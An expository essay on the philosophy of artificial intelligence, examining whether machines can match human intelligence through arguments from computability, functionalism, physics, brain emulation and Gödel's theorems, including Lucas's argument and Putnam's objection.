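# Whether Machines Can Match Human Intelligence, and the Arguments That the Mind Is Too Complex to Reproduce

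## What it would mean to reproduce human intelligence, and the ways it could be impossible

Whether a machine could match human intelligence is a central question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). Many computer scientists and philosophers think one could, either because they take thinking to be a kind of computation or because they expect machines to achieve the same results by other means. Many mathematicians, philosophers and biologists have disagreed. Some hold that human insight goes beyond anything a computer can calculate. Others argue that the brain is too intricate or unpredictable to model, or that thought needs a living body or a conscious mind. The dispute has practical importance because many catastrophe scenarios assume machines that equal or surpass people at most kinds of thinking. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: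 Artificial Intelligence without Fear* that such machines are impossible "for mathematical reasons".

The two sides often talk past each other, because "reproduce" and "impossible" each have several meanings.

### Matching, simulating, emulating, having

A child adding 27 and 15 on paper adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. A pocket calculator also gets 42, though its circuits work in binary and never carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The calculator is a *functional match* for the child because it gives equally good outputs for the same inputs, by whatever means. A program whose state always showed which column she had reached would be a *simulation* of her. If it also went through her own steps, including the carry, it would be an *emulation*. A separate term, *instantiation*, means really having a property rather than representing it. Most people would say that the calculator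 really adds, and that the emulated child does too.

A simulated storm, by contrast, is not a real storm. A weather model tracks wind and rain from hour to hour, and a finer model tracks them more closely, but no level of detail makes anything in the computer room wet. Functional match hardly applies here, since a storm has no task to perform. Chess is like addition, because the games a program wins are real games. This is true even though the program can beat a grandmaster by searching millions of positions that no grandmaster would consider, which makes it a poor emulation of a human player.

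If someone scanned a brain and ran an accurate model of every cell in it, this emulation would presumably talk just as the brain's owner does. Whether it would understand anything depends on whether understanding is like addition, which is still real addition when a computer simulates it, or like rain, which makes nothing wet when simulated. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes the first view. He writes that some emulations "can be the real thing", especially when what is emulated consists of information, as he thinks cognition does.

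Authors define "simulation" and "emulation" differently. For Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, one agent simulates another if it computes the same function by any method, and emulates it if it also uses the same algorithm, perhaps with the same data structures. Landgrebe and Smith define a simulation as a model that imitates how a process unfolds over time, so that one can infer the end state from the starting state. They define an emulation as one entity's imitation of another's behaviour.

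Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith's definitions agree with his, which seems generous, because a calculator imitates behaviour too. In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made the ability to "emulate human dialogue behaviour" a condition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that equals humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A machine could meet that condition by talking well, whatever went on inside it. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) treat a weather forecast as a "partial emulation" of the weather, which most people would call a simulation. But a premise of their book is that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only through a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, which they say requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. Emulation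 in the 2019 paper meant copying what people do, but in the book it means copying the system that produces that behaviour. Someone can accept that a machine must copy the behaviour without accepting that it must copy the system, and most of Rapaport's reply depends on this distinction.

### Turing machines and what they settle

Defining "impossible" requires some mathematics. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, which is still the standard model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed table of instructions specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. Turing also described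 a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine once it has that machine's instructions on its own tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as a bare-bones model of almost every modern digital computer.

Turing had a human clerk in mind. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he assumed that the clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, sees only a limited stretch of paper at once, and changes one square at a time. Logicians call a procedure "effective" if it has finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight from the person carrying it out with pencil and paper. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective procedure. The American logician Alonzo Church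 independently arrived at an equivalent claim, and later attempts to define the same idea all produced the same class of functions, which many logicians consider strong evidence for the thesis. It still has no generally accepted proof, and Turing thought that every argument for it was ultimately an appeal to intuition.

A function is *computable* if some Turing machine can produce its values. Not every function is computable. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will eventually stop.

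The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. It leaves open whether the rest of what a brain does is calculation, so it does not establish that brains are computers. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave the name "Church-Turing fallacy" to the belief that the thesis implies the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is computation. The mistake is easy to make. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* is a blog post by a philosopher who found it in a newly printed encyclopedia's entry on artificial intelligence, published under the philosopher's own name. To get from rote calculation to a simulated brain, one needs a further claim about physics, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.

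The Church-Turing thesis does not limit what every conceivable machine could compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imaginary device that completes each step in half the time of the one before. It finishes infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first step, so it can report whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in general. Nobody knows how to build such a device, or whether physics would allow anything like it. But "uncomputable" means only that Turing machines cannot compute it, so a brain that did something uncomputable would not necessarily be supernatural.

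### Four meanings of "machines cannot do this"

The boldest claim is that some human ability is uncomputable. If so, no program could reproduce it, even with faster chips or more data. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose claim this about mathematical insight. Their argument relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it.

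An ability might instead be computable but *intractable*, meaning that the time or memory it needs grows too fast for anyone to supply as the problem gets larger. For example, one can test whether a formula of elementary logic is true in every case by writing out each combination of true and false for its variables. With n variables, that takes 2ⁿ rows. Ten variables need 1,024 rows and a hundred need about 10³⁰, so the method is always correct but impractical for long formulas. A recent claimed proof that no practical method could learn human-like behaviour from data is an argument from intractability. Intractability results usually concern the general problem, however, and Rapaport points out that people solve particular cases of intractable problems all the time.

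Another possibility is an *unobtainable model*, a program that could exist, and even run on ordinary hardware, but that nobody could write or learn from data. Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI is mainly of this kind. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system, in a technical sense that also covers the weather, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument and adds that it is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". They require the model to be "adequate" and "synoptic", which Simon (2023), in a review of their earlier book, takes to mean good enough for a full emulation.

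Rapaport distinguishes two versions of the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically. The epistemic version is that nobody currently knows a method for doing so, and the logical version is that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the logical version, and they compare it to the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. Rapaport objects that they give no proof of that kind and support the logical claim with evidence for the epistemic one. The comparison is also awkward because the halting problem is uncomputable, whereas their own argument is mostly about what scientists and engineers can construct.

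Arguments from the fine detail of neurons combine intractability with the unobtainable model, since someone would have to measure all that detail and then have enough computing power to simulate it. Arguments from common sense rely mostly on the unobtainable model, because the critics think nobody could write down or collect everything that people take for granted.

A critic can also grant that a machine might match every human output and still deny that it would understand or feel anything. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, leads to this conclusion. So does biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on specific biological processes. Some arguments from the living body also concern whether a machine would understand or feel anything, while others concern what it could do.

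A working machine would count against the first three claims, at least for the ability it displayed. If a program does something reliably, then that performance was computable with the resources available, and somebody obtained the model. No performance, however good, would refute the claim about missing understanding. But a lack of understanding alone is no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task, so the Chinese room argument does not count against a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

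The same objection can be read as several of these claims. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sorted fourteen objections to conscious digital machines by how strong they are and by whether they concern a system's outputs, its algorithm or its physical make-up. One of their examples is the complaint that neuroscientists focus too much on neurons firing and neglect everything else in the brain. This could mean that the brain's real computation is too complex for a digital machine to complete in a feasible time, that the process has to be analogue, or that the chemistry itself matters. On the mildest reading, it only narrows down which algorithms would work, so it is not an objection to digital minds.

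### The objections Turing foresaw

Earlier versions of most of these arguments appear in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The game tests only for a functional match in conversation. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, described the paper as propaganda more than philosophy.

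Turing answered nine objections. Some have dated badly (he took telepathy seriously), but four are still in use.

- The mathematical objection is that theorems such as Gödel's set limits on machines from which the human mind is free. Turing replied that nobody had proved the mind free of them. A person who catches one machine in an error has also beaten only that machine, and there may be others cleverer again.
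- The argument from consciousness he took from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either.
- The argument from continuity in the nervous system starts from the fact that nerve impulses vary smoothly while digital computers move in jumps. Turing accepted the difference and denied that the interrogator could exploit it. A digital machine could not predict the exact answer that an analogue one would give for π, but it could choose at random among values close to 3.14, in suitable proportions, and pass for it.
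- The argument from informality of behaviour is that no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation, for instance when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing agreed about rules that people consciously follow. He added that there might still be laws of nature that govern what people do, and that nobody could ever claim to have searched long enough to rule them out.

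To support that last reply, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it answered with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. He meant to show that failing to find a system's laws is not evidence that it has none. Though he did not remark on it, the program was also tiny and computable, yet nobody could have worked out a model of it from its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith think anyone who tries to model a human being is in roughly the same position. Turing, however, already had a model of his program because he had written it.

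### Which human?

Even a purely functional question needs a standard of comparison. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro's questions about the claim that a machine could have the same outputs as a human: "What sort of machine? What outputs? And what sort of human?"

One possible standard for matching human intelligence is the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult", which *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and the newer GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory storage an especially weak point. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system that could store no new memories but had full marks elsewhere would score 90 per cent, though an employer might find it less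 than 90 per cent as useful as a human colleague.

No human being could match the best expert in every field. Machines might meet that standard in mathematics long before they match an average adult at running a household, so the same system can look superhuman or deficient depending on who is comparing. Because people differ widely in ability, Rapaport prefers a standard based on the range of human ability, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within it.

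He also describes AGI as a single system that can do most or all of the separate tasks of today's AI in a coordinated way. Requiring all of them is much stricter than requiring most, and Landgrebe and Smith require more than either. Their AGI must be able to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments, where they consider inexact predictions insufficient. For self-driving cars, they want the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers lack such reliability and that the sensible test is whether serious accidents decrease.

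The standard chosen for matching human intelligence also determines how much an impossibility argument can prove. Most of these arguments concern one ability, such as mathematical insight or open-ended conversation. If machines can never have that ability, then no machine will ever have every human ability. But a machine without it could still do better than the average adult, or the best expert, at nearly everything else.

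## The argument that whatever a brain does, a computer could do

Some people who expect machines to match human intelligence argue from what mental states are, some from the laws of physics, and some from the prospect of copying a brain in software. One can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two. Most engineers need none of them, because they are trying to get the same results without copying a brain.

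### Minds as programs

In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a mental state is like a state of a computing machine. Many philosophers at the time held that pain is a certain kind of brain activity. Putnam objected that an octopus can presumably feel pain too, though its nervous system is very different from a human's. He suggested that the octopus and the human share a state that does the same job. Injury causes the state, which makes the animal pull away and avoid whatever hurt it. *Functionalism* is the view that this job, or causal role, makes the state what it is. *Multiple realizability* is the claim that different materials can fill the same role. Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, added that the brain thinks by manipulating symbols in an inner language, following rules that depend only on the symbols' form, much as a computer does.

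Together these ideas give an argument for thinking machines.

1. What makes something a belief, a pain or a plan is its causal role: what brings it about, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour results.
2. Different materials can fill the same causal role.
3. The roles that matter for thinking are computational, so some program specifies them.
4. Therefore a computer running that program would have the same mental states.

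The usual objection to defining mental states by their roles is that this leaves out experience, because something could react to injury exactly as a person does and feel nothing. Functionalists deny that this is possible, and some argue against it by imagining chips that replace a person's neurons one at a time. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) hypothesizes that any suitable computational system could be conscious, and proposes investigating this with computer experiments.

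At least one case of multiple realizability is simple enough to write as an equation. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with no neurons that grows as a network of tubes. When experimenters put it in a maze with food at several points, it eventually connects the food by short routes. Each tube has a length L, a flow Q and a conductivity D, which measures how easily fluid passes through it. The mould's behaviour fits a rule in which the flow settles into the pattern that minimises the total of ½(L/D)Q² over all the tubes, provided that whatever enters a junction also leaves it. Electric current in a network of resistors follows the same rule, so the mould and the resistors solve the same problem in different materials. Solé and colleagues add that the mould does not calculate the answer in any representational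 sense, and that part of the solution comes from the maze, which people designed.

Nobody has a comparable equation for a human mind, and the slime mould example doesn't show that silicon could fill every role that living tissue fills. Campero and colleagues mention a hypothetical silicon duplicate of a human being, which in ordinary air would breathe out silicon dioxide, or sand. If a role includes breathing out carbon dioxide, silicon cannot fill it. The more physical detail a role includes, the fewer materials can fill it, so a functionalist has to say how much of what a neuron does belongs to the role. Many materials could probably replace a neuron if only the timing of its electrical pulses matters, but perhaps very few could if its internal chemistry matters too.

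The premise that the roles are computational is ambiguous in a similar way. Campero and colleagues separate the claim that a mind consists in computing certain functions from the claim that it consists in computing them in a certain way. Two standard ways of sorting a list show the difference. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours in the wrong order. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both return the same sorted list. Someone who thinks that only the output matters, as Turing did about conversation, will accept any machine that gives the right answers, while someone who thinks that the method matters will want an emulation of the brain. One can also hold that the brain's computation is analogue, in which case a digital machine might only approximate it.

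### Does a rock run every program?

The claim that the brain runs a program is informative only if some things do not run that program. The mathematics of computation describes abstract machines but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes, does not explain how physical objects relate to them. On the simplest account, an object runs a program if one can pair its physical states with the program's states so that both go through the same sequence.

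Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, argued in 1988 that on this account every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind his desk contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

With enough labels, the states of any object that keeps changing can be matched to the steps of any program. A turnstile, for example, unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when they push through. Over four seconds, it might be locked, unlocked, locked and unlocked. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in the same time. If we label the rock's first and third states "locked" and its second and fourth "unlocked", it has gone through the turnstile's sequence. If matching states in this way counts as running a program,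 the functionalist argument implies that the rock has every possible mind.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it would also have behaved as the program specifies under other circumstances. If someone had pushed the locked turnstile without paying, it would have stayed locked. The rock has no comparable input, and its labels were chosen afterwards to fit a single history. Chalmers found this test too easy, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could pass it for any program that takes no input. He therefore also required the object to have a separate part for each part of the program's state, with the parts influencing one another as the program specifies. A word processor's state has a vast number of parts, and there is no reason to think that the molecules in Searle's wall influence one another in the required pattern.

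The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini instead defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule that depends on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. By this definition, a rock does not compute because it has no function. A stomach has a function, but it does not compute either, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food.

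These replies seem to me enough to rebut the claim that a rock runs every program, though philosophers still disagree about what it means to implement one.

Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, discuss a weaker problem that Chalmers's test does not solve. If a system computes whenever it would have responded lawfully to different starting conditions, then every deterministic physical system computes some function, and the planets compute their own orbits. Copeland has tried to avoid this result without giving up this account of computation. But a functionalist could accept that a rock computes something uninteresting, as long as it does not also compute what a brain does.

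The triviality objection has no bearing on performance in any case. Nobody has ever typed a letter on Searle's wall.

### Porcelain and mainframes

Multiple realizability also affects what counts as evidence about the mind. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij accuse cognitive scientists of saying they accept it and then reasoning as if it were false. The paper compares two historical attempts to copy something.

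Europeans tried for centuries to make Chinese porcelain, using materials such as glass, soapstone and animal bones. Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, finally produced the hard kind in 1708. Porcelain is a substance that very few recipes produce. The way to check a copy is to compare its properties with the original's, and each further match justifies more confidence.

The Soviet Union and its allies began copying IBM's System/360 mainframe computers in 1967 and had produced their first machine by 1971. They wanted machines that would run IBM's software and give the same outputs, but the internal design could differ. One model, the ES-1040, combined features that no single IBM model had. Comparing circuits would have been a poor test of these copies. Guest and colleagues point out that two identical laptops can show completely different pixels, while a laptop and a tiny single-board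 computer can play the same video on very different hardware.

Guest and colleagues argue that if the mind is a computation, researchers should judge models of it as the Soviet engineers judged their mainframes. Many researchers instead measure how closely an artificial neural network's activity correlates with brain recordings, and treat a high correlation as evidence that the network works as the brain does. Guest and colleagues think this method makes sense only if the mind is like porcelain.

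The criticism is fair when someone infers a shared mechanism from a correlation alone, but it goes too far in calling correlations irrelevant. Multiple realizability implies that many algorithms could produce the same behaviour, but researchers can still look for evidence of which one the brain uses. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, produce the same result through different half-sorted lists, so anyone who could watch the computer's memory could tell them apart. The Soviet engineers had no reason to ask which method IBM's circuits used.

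The paper also argues that a working design for a mind may be very hard to find, even if infinitely many exist, because far more designs would fail. The Soviet engineers had help from industrial espionage and from knowing IBM's instruction set, the list of basic commands from which every program for the machine is built. Nobody has such a list for the brain. Guest and colleagues call a family of views "makeism", including the belief that if the mind is a computation, people can build one. They reject that belief and think that building a mind is intractable. So someone can accept every step of the functionalist argument and still expect that no machine will ever match a human being.

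### The argument from physics

Another argument avoids the question of what mental states are.

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. Therefore a universal computer can simulate the brain.

Given a suitable body or keyboard, an accurate simulation would presumably also do what the brain does.

One objection is that the brain is not only a physical system, because a non-physical mind acts on it. Another is that a brain does little without a body and surroundings, but those are physical too, and the simulation could include them with more computation. The more serious doubts concern the claim about universal computers, known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

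In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the British physicist David Deutsch stated a version of the Church-Turing principle in which a universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realised with finite resources. He pointed out that a Turing machine does not satisfy this principle if classical physics is true. A classical particle's position can vary continuously, so there are more possible positions than finite strings of symbols to describe them, and a Turing machine can store most positions only approximately. Deutsch therefore described a quantum version of the universal machine and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle.

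This does not mean that simulating a brain would require a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one to any accuracy by multiplying large tables of numbers. But the tables can become impractically large. Describing n quantum bits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 quantum bits need about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers may make some impractical calculations practical, but they cannot compute any function that a Turing machine cannot.

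Mathematicians have proved that universal Turing machines exist and that quantum computers can compute nothing beyond them, but nobody has proved that computers can simulate every process in nature. Deutsch's principle is a reasonable conjecture that physicists have not derived from the known laws, and those laws are incomplete, since no accepted theory combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Even standard quantum theory does not guarantee the principle, because it allows any change over time that is "unitary", which roughly means that the probabilities still add up to one, and some unitary changes would encode answers to the halting problem. No experiment has found such a process.

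Many people would accept a weaker version, in which the computer simulates the system as closely as anyone likes but not perfectly. In some systems small errors grow quickly, which is why weather forecasts fail after a week or two, and a simulated brain might drift away from the original in the same way. That would be a problem for predicting what a particular person will say next week, but much less of a problem for building a machine as intelligent as a person, since a weather model that no longer matches the real weather can still produce realistic weather. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could obtain an adequate model of such a system. Deutsch's principle doesn't refute that objection, because it implies only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone could find it.

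### Copeland's warning

People sometimes overlook these uncertainties and cite the Church-Turing thesis as if it already covered brains, which is the fallacy that Copeland warned against. Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of computationalism use the thesis to suggest that mathematics has proved them right. In a typical example, the encyclopedia entry that prompted *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* stated that if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers can perform any computation, memory permitting, "and can reproduce mental processes". The claim about computation is a fair enough summary of the thesis, but the claim about mental processes follows only if those processes are computations, which is the point in dispute.

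The mistake is easier to make because in 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern versions of the Church-Turing thesis that extend it to physics and cognitive science transform it. If scientists discovered a brain process that no Turing machine could simulate, Deutsch's principle would be false, but the Church-Turing thesis could still be true, since nobody would have found a new procedure for a clerk with pencil and paper.

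Nor would Deutsch's principle, if true, show that the brain is a computer. It applies equally to storms and stomachs.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

An argument that a simulation could exist gives no reason to expect one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, went further and argued that "AI", which he defined as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, will exist "before long", meaning within centuries.

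1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops them from using that capacity, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers calls anything a machine if its parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. By this standard a heart is a machine, and so is a brain that relies on uncomputable physics. Penrose thinks the brain does rely on such physics, but Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a device that uses the same processes. Such a device would not be a computer in Turing's sense, so it would show only that something artificial could match a person, not that a program could. The objection Chalmers takes most seriously here is that non-physical processes affect the brain and that nobody could emulate them. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about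 consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this form.

Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. He supports this premise partly by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so the uncertainty about Deutsch's principle applies to his argument too. He also relies on the general progress of science. But according to an essay in The New Atlantis, an American magazine, whole-brain emulation will have to wait until someone knows which physical properties of the brain a simulation can leave out. The essay also raises the question of what in the brain corresponds to a computer's instruction set, which the Soviet engineers knew for IBM's machines but nobody knows for the mind.

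In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers argues that a brute-force physical emulation could work without much theoretical understanding, and that the understanding could come later from experiments on the emulation. He is right that this approach needs less theory, because someone who copies everything does not need to know what to leave out. But copying everything means measuring and simulating an enormous amount of detail, so not knowing which details matter makes the project harder, possibly too hard ever to finish. Chalmers expected simulations of individual cells and their connections to be very good by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of neurons and the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

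Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object to the remaining premise, that an emulated brain would be AI. They argue that a system could behave like a person and still lack understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute here by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He also defines an emulation as a simulation detailed enough to roughly reproduce the original's behaviour. These two definitions make the premise nearly true by definition, and the argument supports only the claim that a machine could match human behaviour.

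Chalmers calls anything that might stop people from using their capacity a *defeater*. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, since people might not want to build AI, or governments might prevent it. He thought motivation was the most likely obstacle to the whole sequence of steps from AI to superintelligence. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

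Chalmers counts as defeaters only things that keep people from using a capacity they have. If anything that prevented AI counted, the conclusion would be almost empty. He concedes, however, that a lack of resources could be classified either way. If an emulation needed more computing power than anyone could ever supply, one could call this a defeater, which would leave the argument intact, or proof that people never had the capacity, which would make a premise false. An argument from intractability is a claim that such an obstacle exists, so calling the obstacle a defeater would not answer it.

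### Aircraft and birds

Chalmers also gave an argument that does not require copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The main objection is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion. Octopuses evolved intelligence separately from mammals, which counts somewhat against the objection, but they have not reached the human level. Chalmers came to think that the argument from evolution should play only a supporting role.

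Still, a process can produce an ability without a blueprint, as evolution and machine learning both do. In machine learning, the builders choose a learning method and supply data, and the system acquires abilities that nobody wrote into it. Today's language models came about this way. In 2010, Chalmers listed machine learning as one possible route to AI, along with artificial evolution and direct programming, though he doubted that the last would succeed.

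Flight is the standard analogy for matching an ability by other means. Aircraft use fixed wings and engines instead of flapping, feathered wings, but nobody says that they only simulate flying. For a long time inventors built machines with flapping wings, and powered flight arrived when they treated lift and propulsion as separate problems. If intelligence is like flight, a machine could have it without neurons, and the difficulty of mapping a brain would be irrelevant, as the difficulty of making artificial feathers was for aircraft.

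The analogy with flight has limits. Engineers could tell at once whether a machine had left the ground, whereas people disagree about what would count as intelligence. The same theory of lift applies to metal and feathered wings, but no comparably well-understood theory covers both brains and computers. Aircraft fly faster than birds and carry more, but no airliner can perch on a branch, feed itself or reproduce. Computers could likewise surpass people in some abilities and lack others. The analogy is therefore good evidence that a machine can match a particular ability without copying the creature that has it, but much weaker evidence that a machine can match all of a creature's abilities at once.

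One way to test Landgrebe and Smith's premise that only emulation will work is to see which abilities machines acquire without it. In related work, Solé and colleagues place cells, brains, robots and combinations of these on charts of possible designs, and find large regions where nobody has yet observed any form of cognition. They say the gaps in their chart of organisms and devices without brains do not indicate impossible forms of cognition. Evolution has explored only a narrow range of designs, and experimenters tend to build what they already know how to build. But they also allow that physical constraints may keep some regions empty.

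### From possible to expected

If the functionalist argument is sound, some program would give a computer a mind, but the argument doesn't establish how long that program would be or how anyone could find it. If the argument from physics is sound, some computation would simulate a brain, though it might need more memory than the universe could hold. Both conclusions concern only what is possible in principle, and neither is a reason to expect human-level machines this century rather than in the next millennium.

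The time frame in Chalmers's argument comes from his judgement about technical progress, not from the philosophy. In 2010 he wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. The statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, had predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000.

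## Whether mathematical insight or quantum physics puts the mind beyond computers

Lucas and Penrose base their claim that mathematical insight is uncomputable on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Penrose then built on this claim to propose a theory about quantum physics in the brain.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to check every proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system would prove even that 0 = 1.

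Let F be any consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. Gödel's first theorem is that some true sentence of arithmetic has no proof in F, and logicians call the one he constructed G(F). His second theorem is that F also cannot prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency.

To construct G(F), Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then used substitution to build a sentence about its own code number. Take the formula "F has no proof of the sentence that results from writing the number x into formula number x", where x is a blank to fill in. Suppose this formula's own code number is 5,000 (real code numbers are far larger). Writing 5,000 in the blank gives "F has no proof of the sentence that results from writing the number 5,000 into formula number 5,000". The sentence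 that results from writing 5,000 into formula number 5,000 is this same sentence, so in effect it means "this sentence is not provable in F".

Suppose F proved G(F). The proof would have a code number, and F could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G(F). F would then have proved both G(F) and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), which is what G(F) means, so G(F) is true.

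The second theorem follows because F can reproduce this reasoning and prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved its own consistency, Con(F), it could combine the two and prove G(F), which it cannot do. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, notes that G(F) and Con(F) are equivalent and that both have the simple form "every number has property R", where a computer can check whether any given number has R. Logicians call sentences of this form Π₁ sentences. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is another example.

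### Lucas's challenge

Lucas presented his argument to the Oxford Philosophical Society in 1959 and published it in 1961. It goes roughly like this.

1. If a machine reproduces a person's mind, the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. People can do elementary arithmetic and do not assert everything, so F must include arithmetic and be consistent.
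3. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. Therefore the machine does not reproduce the person's mind.
6. The same reasoning works against any other machine that someone proposes.

Giving the machine G(F) as an extra axiom produces a different formal system with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine with a routine that generates one Gödel sentence after another without end would still have a Gödel sentence outside its infinite list. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, the text of a 1990 lecture, follows this contest between person and machine into the transfinite ordinals, which mathematicians use to count past infinity. No mechanical procedure can name all of these ordinals, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that the person might therefore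 run out of names too. Lucas answers that the person only has to take the next step each time, while the machine's defender has to invent the new names.

Lucas claims only that for each machine there is one thing a person can do that it cannot, not that people are better than machines in general. In *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003), a talk from 1996, he repeats his earlier concession that people might one day create something out of silicon with a mind of its own. He denies only that it would be a Turing machine.

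### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection when Lucas first described the argument to him. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To know that G(F) itself is true, which F cannot prove, the person has to know that F is consistent.

In *Satan stultified*, a reprint of a 1968 reply to his critics, Lucas (2003) sets out the step that Putnam rejected, from "I can see that if F is consistent, G(F) is true" to "if F is consistent, I can see that G(F) is true". These are different claims. Anyone holding a lottery ticket can see that if it has won, they are rich, but it doesn't follow that if it has won, they can see that they are rich.

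Lucas replied that his argument is a dialogue in which his opponent supplies the missing knowledge. He would ask whoever proposed the machine whether it can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, the machine is inconsistent and would assert anything, so it is a poor model of a mind. If it cannot, there is something it cannot prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas compared this to Oxford's two sets of examinations, where a machine that fails to show consistency fails the first and a consistent machine fails the second because it cannot produce its Gödel sentence.

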